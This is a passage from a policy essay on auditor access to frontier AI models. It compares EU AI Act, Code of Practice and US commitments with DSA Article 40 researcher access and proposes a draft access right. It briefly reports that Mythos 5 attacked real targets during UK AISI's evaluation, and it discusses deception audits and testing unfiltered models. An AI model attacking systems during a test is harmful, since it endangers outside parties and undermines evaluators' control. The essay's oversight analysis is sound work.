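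*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, grades audits by the assurance they provide instead of the access auditors had. Its four levels run from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should withstand deception by the company. Adding query features doesn't necessarily raise an audit's level, because a dishonest developer can falsify log probabilities as well as text. At OpenAI, the investigators had access to raw reasoning but relied on the company's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. They noticed no sign of redaction, which is some reassurance but weaker evidence than independent proof.

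### What the law requires

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when other information isn't enough. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

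The article doesn't mention log probabilities, reasoning traces, filters or model versions. Its wording is probably broad enough to cover them all. But each request must state its purpose and reasons, so the Commission's experts need to know which features their tests require. If they asked only for "API access", a company could offer them the same interface its customers use. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations to implementing rules, which would be a natural place to list the features. The Act gives no such right of access to auditors the Commission hasn't appointed.

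The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate access" for external evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

The Code is more specific about monitoring after release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions on the market, to those versions' chains of thought, and to the versions with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model. Signatories don't have to do this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. They also promise not to train on evaluators' queries without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators for good-faith testing.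 These commitments address several problems that auditors face with ordinary accounts. But each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, and an "adequate number" could be as few as two teams or as many as fifty.

American rules require less. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work itself. The listed commitments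 also don't specify what an auditor may see. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by choosing a firm that reads its policies but never queries the model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Disclosures under these laws can show that a company gave auditors little access, but neither law requires it to give more.

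The table compares the texts that are most specific about access with two that are less so.

| Text | Reasoning | Filters | Log probabilities | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce's published terms | Raw | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A handful, including at least one internal model |
| Code of Practice, monitoring after release | Chains of thought | Version with the fewest safety measures | Not mentioned | Most capable on the market |
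| AI Act, Article 92 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "The model concerned" |
| White House commitments for December and January | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of these arrangements lets auditors have the model score text they supply, although audits for copied books and contaminated benchmarks depend on it. This may be because the people who negotiate access are mainly concerned with dangerous capabilities and deception, for which raw reasoning and unfiltered models matter more. Audits for copying and contamination have had less influence on the terms.

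### Few insiders or many outsiders?

Some evaluators argue that the query interface becomes secondary when they are embedded at the developer. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that risks depend on how developers use and govern models internally, which tests through an external interface can't show. Evaluators on the premises can also work under stronger security. The paper recommends starting with the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. It calls for continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least quarterly.

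Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, so an auditor with a public account could not have queried it, whatever features the interface offered.

But the investigation at OpenAI also shows that embedded evaluators still need good query access. The team needed the classifiers turned off and higher rate limits, and it couldn't run the most informative experiments without the main model. Being on the premises mainly made it easier to ask for what it needed. OpenAI changed the settings and supplied more data within days, much faster than an outsider could expect from customer support.

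Embedding also gives access to very few auditors. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six at OpenAI. They can't cover every language, profession and group of users, and the hardest part of many audits is thinking of the right prompt. Suppose an embedded team has a 50% chance of thinking of the situation in which a model misbehaves, and each of 30 outside teams has a 5% chance. If the outside teams' ideas are independent, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 79%. Their ideas would overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but specialists in hiring or medicine would also notice problems that safety researchers might not look for. The AI Evaluator Forum letter itself describes embedding as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

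Outsiders can also check one another's results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that the new access produces useful results. The warning in its title applies to METR's work at Anthropic, where METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. Outsiders who haven't seen that evidence can't try a different interpretation of it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in the EconoTimes report that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

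An embedded team could make some of its work repeatable by publishing the prompts, settings and scoring rules for tests that also apply to a released model. Other auditors could then run the same tests from their own accounts, if the public interface accepts those settings.

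## What do platform data-access laws show about mandating access?

Most access that AI auditors have today depends on the developer's consent. Social media researchers also relied on voluntary access, and the companies later withdrew much of it. The European Union has since given those researchers a legal right to data, and the first years of that right show where a similar one for AI auditors could stall.

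### Access that companies could take back

In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data with academics through Social Science One, a project led by professors at Harvard and Stanford. Its main dataset covered tens of millions of web links and counted how many people had viewed, clicked or shared each one. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Facebook had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't infer. Anyone studying political news with this data had unknowingly excluded many of the people least interested in politics. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Without the published report to compare against, the error might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

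In August of the same year, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory. The team's browser extension copied the political advertisements seen by volunteers who had installed it. Facebook argued that its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required it to protect privacy. An FTC official replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

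The official channels then closed too. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023, and that Meta shut CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Twitter's free academic tier had let approved researchers collect up to 10 million posts a month. Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle admits only applicants who pass a review, and most news organisations don't qualify. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes TikTok's research API as incomplete and full of bugs.

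### Who can ask for what

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated. These include services from Meta, X, Google and TikTok, as well as shopping and pornography sites (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children. Article 40 contains two separate rights that let outside researchers study these risks and check whether the companies' countermeasures work.

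| | Article 40(4) | Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data the company holds, including non-public data | Data publicly accessible on the service, in real time where technically possible |
| Who can apply | Researchers at research organisations | Also researchers at other nonprofit bodies |
| Who decides | A national regulator | The company |
| Time limit | 80 working days for the regulator's decision | "Without undue delay" |

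An applicant under Article 40(4) has to become a "vetted researcher". *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, and show that she can keep the data secure. Her research must concern systemic risks in the EU or measures against them, and the data must be necessary and proportionate for it. She must also publish the results free of charge. The vetting covers one project, so she has to apply again for the next.

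### From application to data

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets out the procedure. Each EU country has a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, that handles requests. A researcher applies through a central website, either to the coordinator in her own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. Her own coordinator can give an opinion, but the company's coordinator decides. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its *Researcher survey report* (2025).

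Companies must publish catalogues of their data to help applicants work out what to ask for. Researchers can also request data that a catalogue omits. The delegated act's examples of data include records of what individual users saw, data used for recommendations, the results of experiments on new features, and changelogs for moderation systems.

Within 80 working days, the coordinator must either send the company a "reasoned request" or tell the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay. The reasoned request states what data the company must provide, by when, for how long and under what conditions.

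The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds either that it doesn't have the data or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would serve the research. The coordinator has 15 days to decide, considering how likely and severe the harm would be and whether the access conditions already prevent it. Under the delegated act, commercial concerns don't automatically justify refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions.

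A company that loses can ask for mediation at its own expense, though the coordinator doesn't have to take part. The company has five working days to ask, the two sides have up to 20 more to appoint a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last another 40. Adding the 80 working days at the start and the two periods of 15 days brings the total to about 33 weeks, and a court case could take it further.

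The coordinator also decides how the researcher receives the data. For sensitive data, it can require a secure processing environment, where the researcher can analyse the data but not take it away. The company or a third party may run this environment, and the operator must log access and provide enough computing power for the project. The company must supply documentation such as codebooks and changelogs, and it can't forbid standard analysis tools unless the reasoned request includes that restriction.

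### Public data and the case against X

Under Article 40(12), the company judges researchers' applications, so access is harder to get than one might expect for data that is already public. A policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports that researchers met inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked each platform for its 1,000 most-viewed posts, which it considered the least burdensome request possible. Every platform refused, the group writes in *EU's X Fine Isn't a Threat to Free Speech*, published by Tech Policy Press.

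The European Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests for data (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers, in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly and set tight quotas. Its terms of service also banned scraping, the automated collection of public pages (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

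The fine did not produce access quickly. X had 90 working days to fix its treatment of researchers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Samuel's *X's Data Access Remedies* (2026) reports that X's first proposals were inadequate and that the Commission accepted a revised set in July 2026. X then had six months to carry them out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The Commission had opened its case in December 2023, so researchers may have waited just over three years by the time X complies.

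In preliminary findings in October 2025, the Commission accused Meta and TikTok of burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A preliminary finding isn't a decision, and a company can still avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments.

Researchers got a much faster result by suing. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, wanted X's public data to study manipulation around Hungary's 2026 election. X refused on 12 December 2025, and the group went to court five days later. It lost at first, but on 17 February 2026 Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to provide access without quotas until 30 June. Alvarado Rincón and her co-authors, who work for the group and the charity that supported it, stress that under the ruling researchers hold the right themselves, can enforce it without waiting for the Commission, and can sue where they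 are based instead of in Ireland. The ruling doesn't bind other German courts.

The speed came from emergency proceedings, which require an urgent reason such as an approaching election. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long before suing. An AI auditor might have a similarly urgent reason if a developer was about to retire the model she was testing.

### Non-public data

Requests for non-public data have gone even more slowly. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened, for data to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team included a legal scholar and two computer scientists. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed five of the seven criteria.

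The applicants failed to prove that they were researchers. Their two universities employed them full-time, but their proof was not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. They also said too little about their independence, data security, choice of data and publication plans. Two of them had taken part in an earlier pilot of the procedure, so inexperience alone doesn't explain these failures. The team concluded that an application is a legal filing by an institution, whose lawyers and security staff need to be involved from the start. They also accept that access to such sensitive data should have strict safeguards.

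Nobody else seems to have done much better. In mid-2026 the law firm Matheson wrote in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that it still expected Ireland's first reasoned request. According to notes published by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference on 16 September that regulators had approved no Article 40(4) applications. She also called the companies' data catalogues superficial.

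Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) gave a conflicting report two weeks earlier in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, writing that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. AlgorithmWatch may have filed a request without yet receiving data. Either way, the procedure had produced at most a handful of approvals almost eleven months after it opened.

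The two routes have failed for different reasons. Companies that judged requests for their own public data had an interest in refusing them. The coordinators have no such interest, but they examine each project closely, and the regulator of one small country, Ireland, handles most of the work. The delay should shrink somewhat as applicants and officials learn the procedure, but that won't reduce the concentration of cases in Ireland.

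Researchers also face pressure from outside the data-access procedure. Alvarado Rincón and her co-authors report that a US congressional committee published the names of European disinformation researchers and that the US government has sanctioned some people involved in enforcing the Act. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how the same committee released the Commission's reasoning in its case against X in January 2026. Although the committee opposes the Act, its release gave researchers their most detailed guide to how the Commission interprets Article 40.

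### The British and American versions

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets a minister make regulations that force online services to give researchers information about online safety. The regulations could specify who qualifies, who decides and how companies may appeal. The Act gives researchers no access until a minister makes them. Ofcom, the media regulator, set out three options in 2025: clarifying existing law, creating new duties with a regulator to enforce them, or sending requests through an independent intermediary. In September 2026 Boutopoulou, who works for a taskforce on the subject, was still arguing that British researchers need better access.

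US senators from both parties introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress hasn't passed it. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would judge research projects and the FTC would enforce access. An AI law could copy this division, since the people best able to judge an experiment rarely have the power to fine a company. The bill would also protect researchers who collect data automatically, if they follow privacy rules. That would have helped the Ad Observatory, and AI auditors want similar protection when they test models from ordinary accounts.

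### ChatGPT under the Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of EU users of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold for designation.

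It is unclear how far the designation reaches beyond search, and many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate the product's functions, and argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Neither reading clearly covers the API, which auditors use for most of their tests.

From January, a vetted researcher could plausibly request several kinds of record that outsiders now lack:

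- which sources ChatGPT cites, and how often users click on them
- past versions of its system prompt, and the dates on which OpenAI changed the model or filters
- how often filters block requests or send them to another model, by topic
- the results of OpenAI's experiments on new features
- a sample of conversations about an election or a health topic, with strict privacy protection

The conversations might be the most valuable, because they would help auditors choose realistic prompts. All these requests would have to concern systemic risks in the EU. OpenAI's European company is Irish, so the requests would probably join those already waiting with the regulator in Dublin.

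Article 40 may not, however, cover log probabilities. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", and finds that companies prefer to limit it to predefined, aggregated datasets. Suppose a researcher asks OpenAI for the probability that ChatGPT's model assigns to a page from a novel. OpenAI could reply that the number doesn't exist because nobody has run that page through the model, and the delegated act names non-existence as a possible justification for not providing data. The researcher could argue that OpenAI can produce the number in a second, but that would mean asking OpenAI to run an experiment, which Article 40 doesn't address.

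It's hard to say which ChatGPT replies are covered by the right to publicly accessible data, because ChatGPT writes each reply for one user. Conversations that users have shared through public links probably count. A court may have to decide whether answers that anyone can obtain by typing a question also count. If they do, OpenAI might have to allow automated collection of them. Its terms of use have forbidden this, and the Commission objected to a similar ban at X. Researchers could then test the consumer product on a much larger scale than the 150 queries every three hours that Wang and colleagues allowed themselves.

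### Records and experiments

Most audits of a model test how it would respond to a given input, but platform data only records past events. In the hiring example, a company's logs might show that its model rejected Maria, but they wouldn't show whether it would have accepted the same CV from Mark unless somebody had happened to send it, so the auditor has to run that query herself. A law modelled on Article 40 would therefore suit some features of model access much better than others.

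| What the auditor wants | Does a record already exist? | What a law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts and changelogs | Yes | Little |
| Reasoning traces from past use or incidents | Yes, if the developer kept them | Protection for users' personal data |
| Reasoning traces for her own queries | No | A working interface that returns them |
| Log probabilities for text she supplies | No | The same, with limits that protect the model's design |
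| Prefill, logit bias, edited history | No, these are settings | A duty to accept them |
| Replies without filters | Rarely | A duty to switch the filters off, and containment |
| A fixed version | The weights exist | A duty to keep them running |

Delays in getting access are a bigger problem for models than for platform data. Posts from an election are still useful a year later, but a model can be replaced within months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol less than two months later. If an auditor had applied for access to GPT-6 Sol on its release day under rules like Article 40's, the regulator could have taken until mid-January to answer. By then, the model might have changed or had few remaining customers.

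Queries also cost more than copies of a file. The delegated act requires adequate computing power for research in a secure environment, but researchers use it to analyse data, not to run the company's product. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, 100 audits a year of 300,000 short queries each would cost $1.3 million. A large developer could afford this, but if it paid directly, it would have a reason to argue over the size of every audit. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay an annual fee towards their own supervision. A similar levy could fund the queries.

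Privacy is less of an obstacle in most model audits than in platform research. Much of the paperwork that stopped Goanta and Iamnitchi exists because platform data describes real people. An auditor who submits invented CVs to a model and asks for log probabilities doesn't need anyone else's personal data, so she could go through a much lighter check than a researcher who wants users' conversations.

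A law on access to models would need a different test for trade secrets. A platform can usually judge the risk of a dataset before handing it over, but a million model queries that are each harmless may together reveal the model's width or help a rival train a copy. The regulator would have to consider how many queries an auditor can send in total and what she may do with the replies. Article 40's duty to propose an alternative would work well here. A developer that objected to scoring text supplied by the auditor could offer rounded or capped scores, and the regulator could ask independent experts whether the audit would still work.

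The comparison with platform data is weakest on misuse. Leaked platform data can expose users, so the safeguards focus on preventing leaks. An unfiltered model can do harm during the test itself, as happened when Mythos 5 attacked real targets in UK AISI's evaluation. A secure environment for such a model has to control what the model can reach on the internet as well as what the auditor can take away. Few of the media regulators that now handle Article 40 requests could assess such an environment, so whoever approves access to models would need their own technical staff or help from a body like UK AISI.

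### Which safeguards to copy

An independent gatekeeper is worth copying despite the delays. X's 4.7% acceptance rate shows the risk of laws that let the company choose researchers, and AI developers currently choose nearly all their evaluators. To avoid Ireland's backlog, the EU could make the Commission the gatekeeper, which already has powers to examine models under the AI Act.

Vetting could be faster if it covered the person and her institution for a few years instead of a single project. Anthropic already verifies organisations before it gives them Mythos 5.2, so the industry has some precedent for this. With standing approval, a vetted auditor might start a project the regulator would have refused. That risk seems small for access to log probabilities or a fixed model version, with a limit on query volume. Access to unfiltered models would still justify approval project by project.

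Secure environments would be easiest to adapt to reasoning traces. The delegated act allows a third party to run the environment. A law on AI models could require this so that the developer can't see the auditor's test questions.

The platform cases are also a reason to keep a second source of data. Giglietto found Facebook's error by comparing two sets of figures, and Weller recommends combining official data with scraping and data donated by users. An AI auditor with official access should likewise keep the right to send the same prompts from an ordinary account and publish any differences in the responses.

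### A draft right to query-level access

A comparable law would have to settle at least these points:

| Point | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above a set number of users or level of capability, both in the API and in the developer's own products |
| Meaning of access | The right to run new queries and to obtain existing records about the model |
| Features | A public list that the regulator updates, including any query setting the developer's own testers use |
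| Version | A named version, with its system prompt and filters, that stays available during the audit and for a year afterwards |
| Volume | Enough queries for the statistical precision the audit needs, paid for from a levy |
| Vetting | Approval of people and institutions for three years; separate approval for unfiltered models |
| Deadline | Ten working days for low-risk features and 40 for the rest |
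| Objections | Only security, misuse and trade secrets, with evidence and a workable alternative; the regulator publishes its decisions |
| Protection | No account suspension for approved work, no training on the auditor's prompts, and no veto over findings |
| Enforcement | Fines, plus a right to seek an urgent order from a court where the auditor is based |

The rule on features would be the most contested. A fixed list would soon be out of date, as providers' recent changes show, and a vague right to "appropriate access" would let a developer offer its ordinary API. Requiring developers to give auditors the features their own testers use avoids both problems and answers the objection that a feature doesn't exist. Developers would reply that internal tools are unstable and poorly documented, and that opening them to outsiders takes engineers away from other work. That is a fair argument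 for a transition period and for exempting small companies, but it's less convincing from companies that have already given embedded evaluators access to internal systems.

A developer might also take a tool away from its own testers to avoid giving it to outsiders. This is unlikely for log probabilities, because a developer computes them whenever it trains a model. But a developer can do without a feature such as prefill, so the regulator would need the power to require it even if the developer's own testers don't have it.

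Ten working days is a guess at what a regulator could manage with standing approvals, and the Irish experience suggests that even a generous deadline can lead mostly to refusals. The law could therefore let low-risk access begin automatically if the regulator missed the deadline. Developers could reasonably object if this applied to unfiltered models, because a mistaken approval could harm outsiders. But the regulator could end access to a capped number of log probabilities if it later found a problem.
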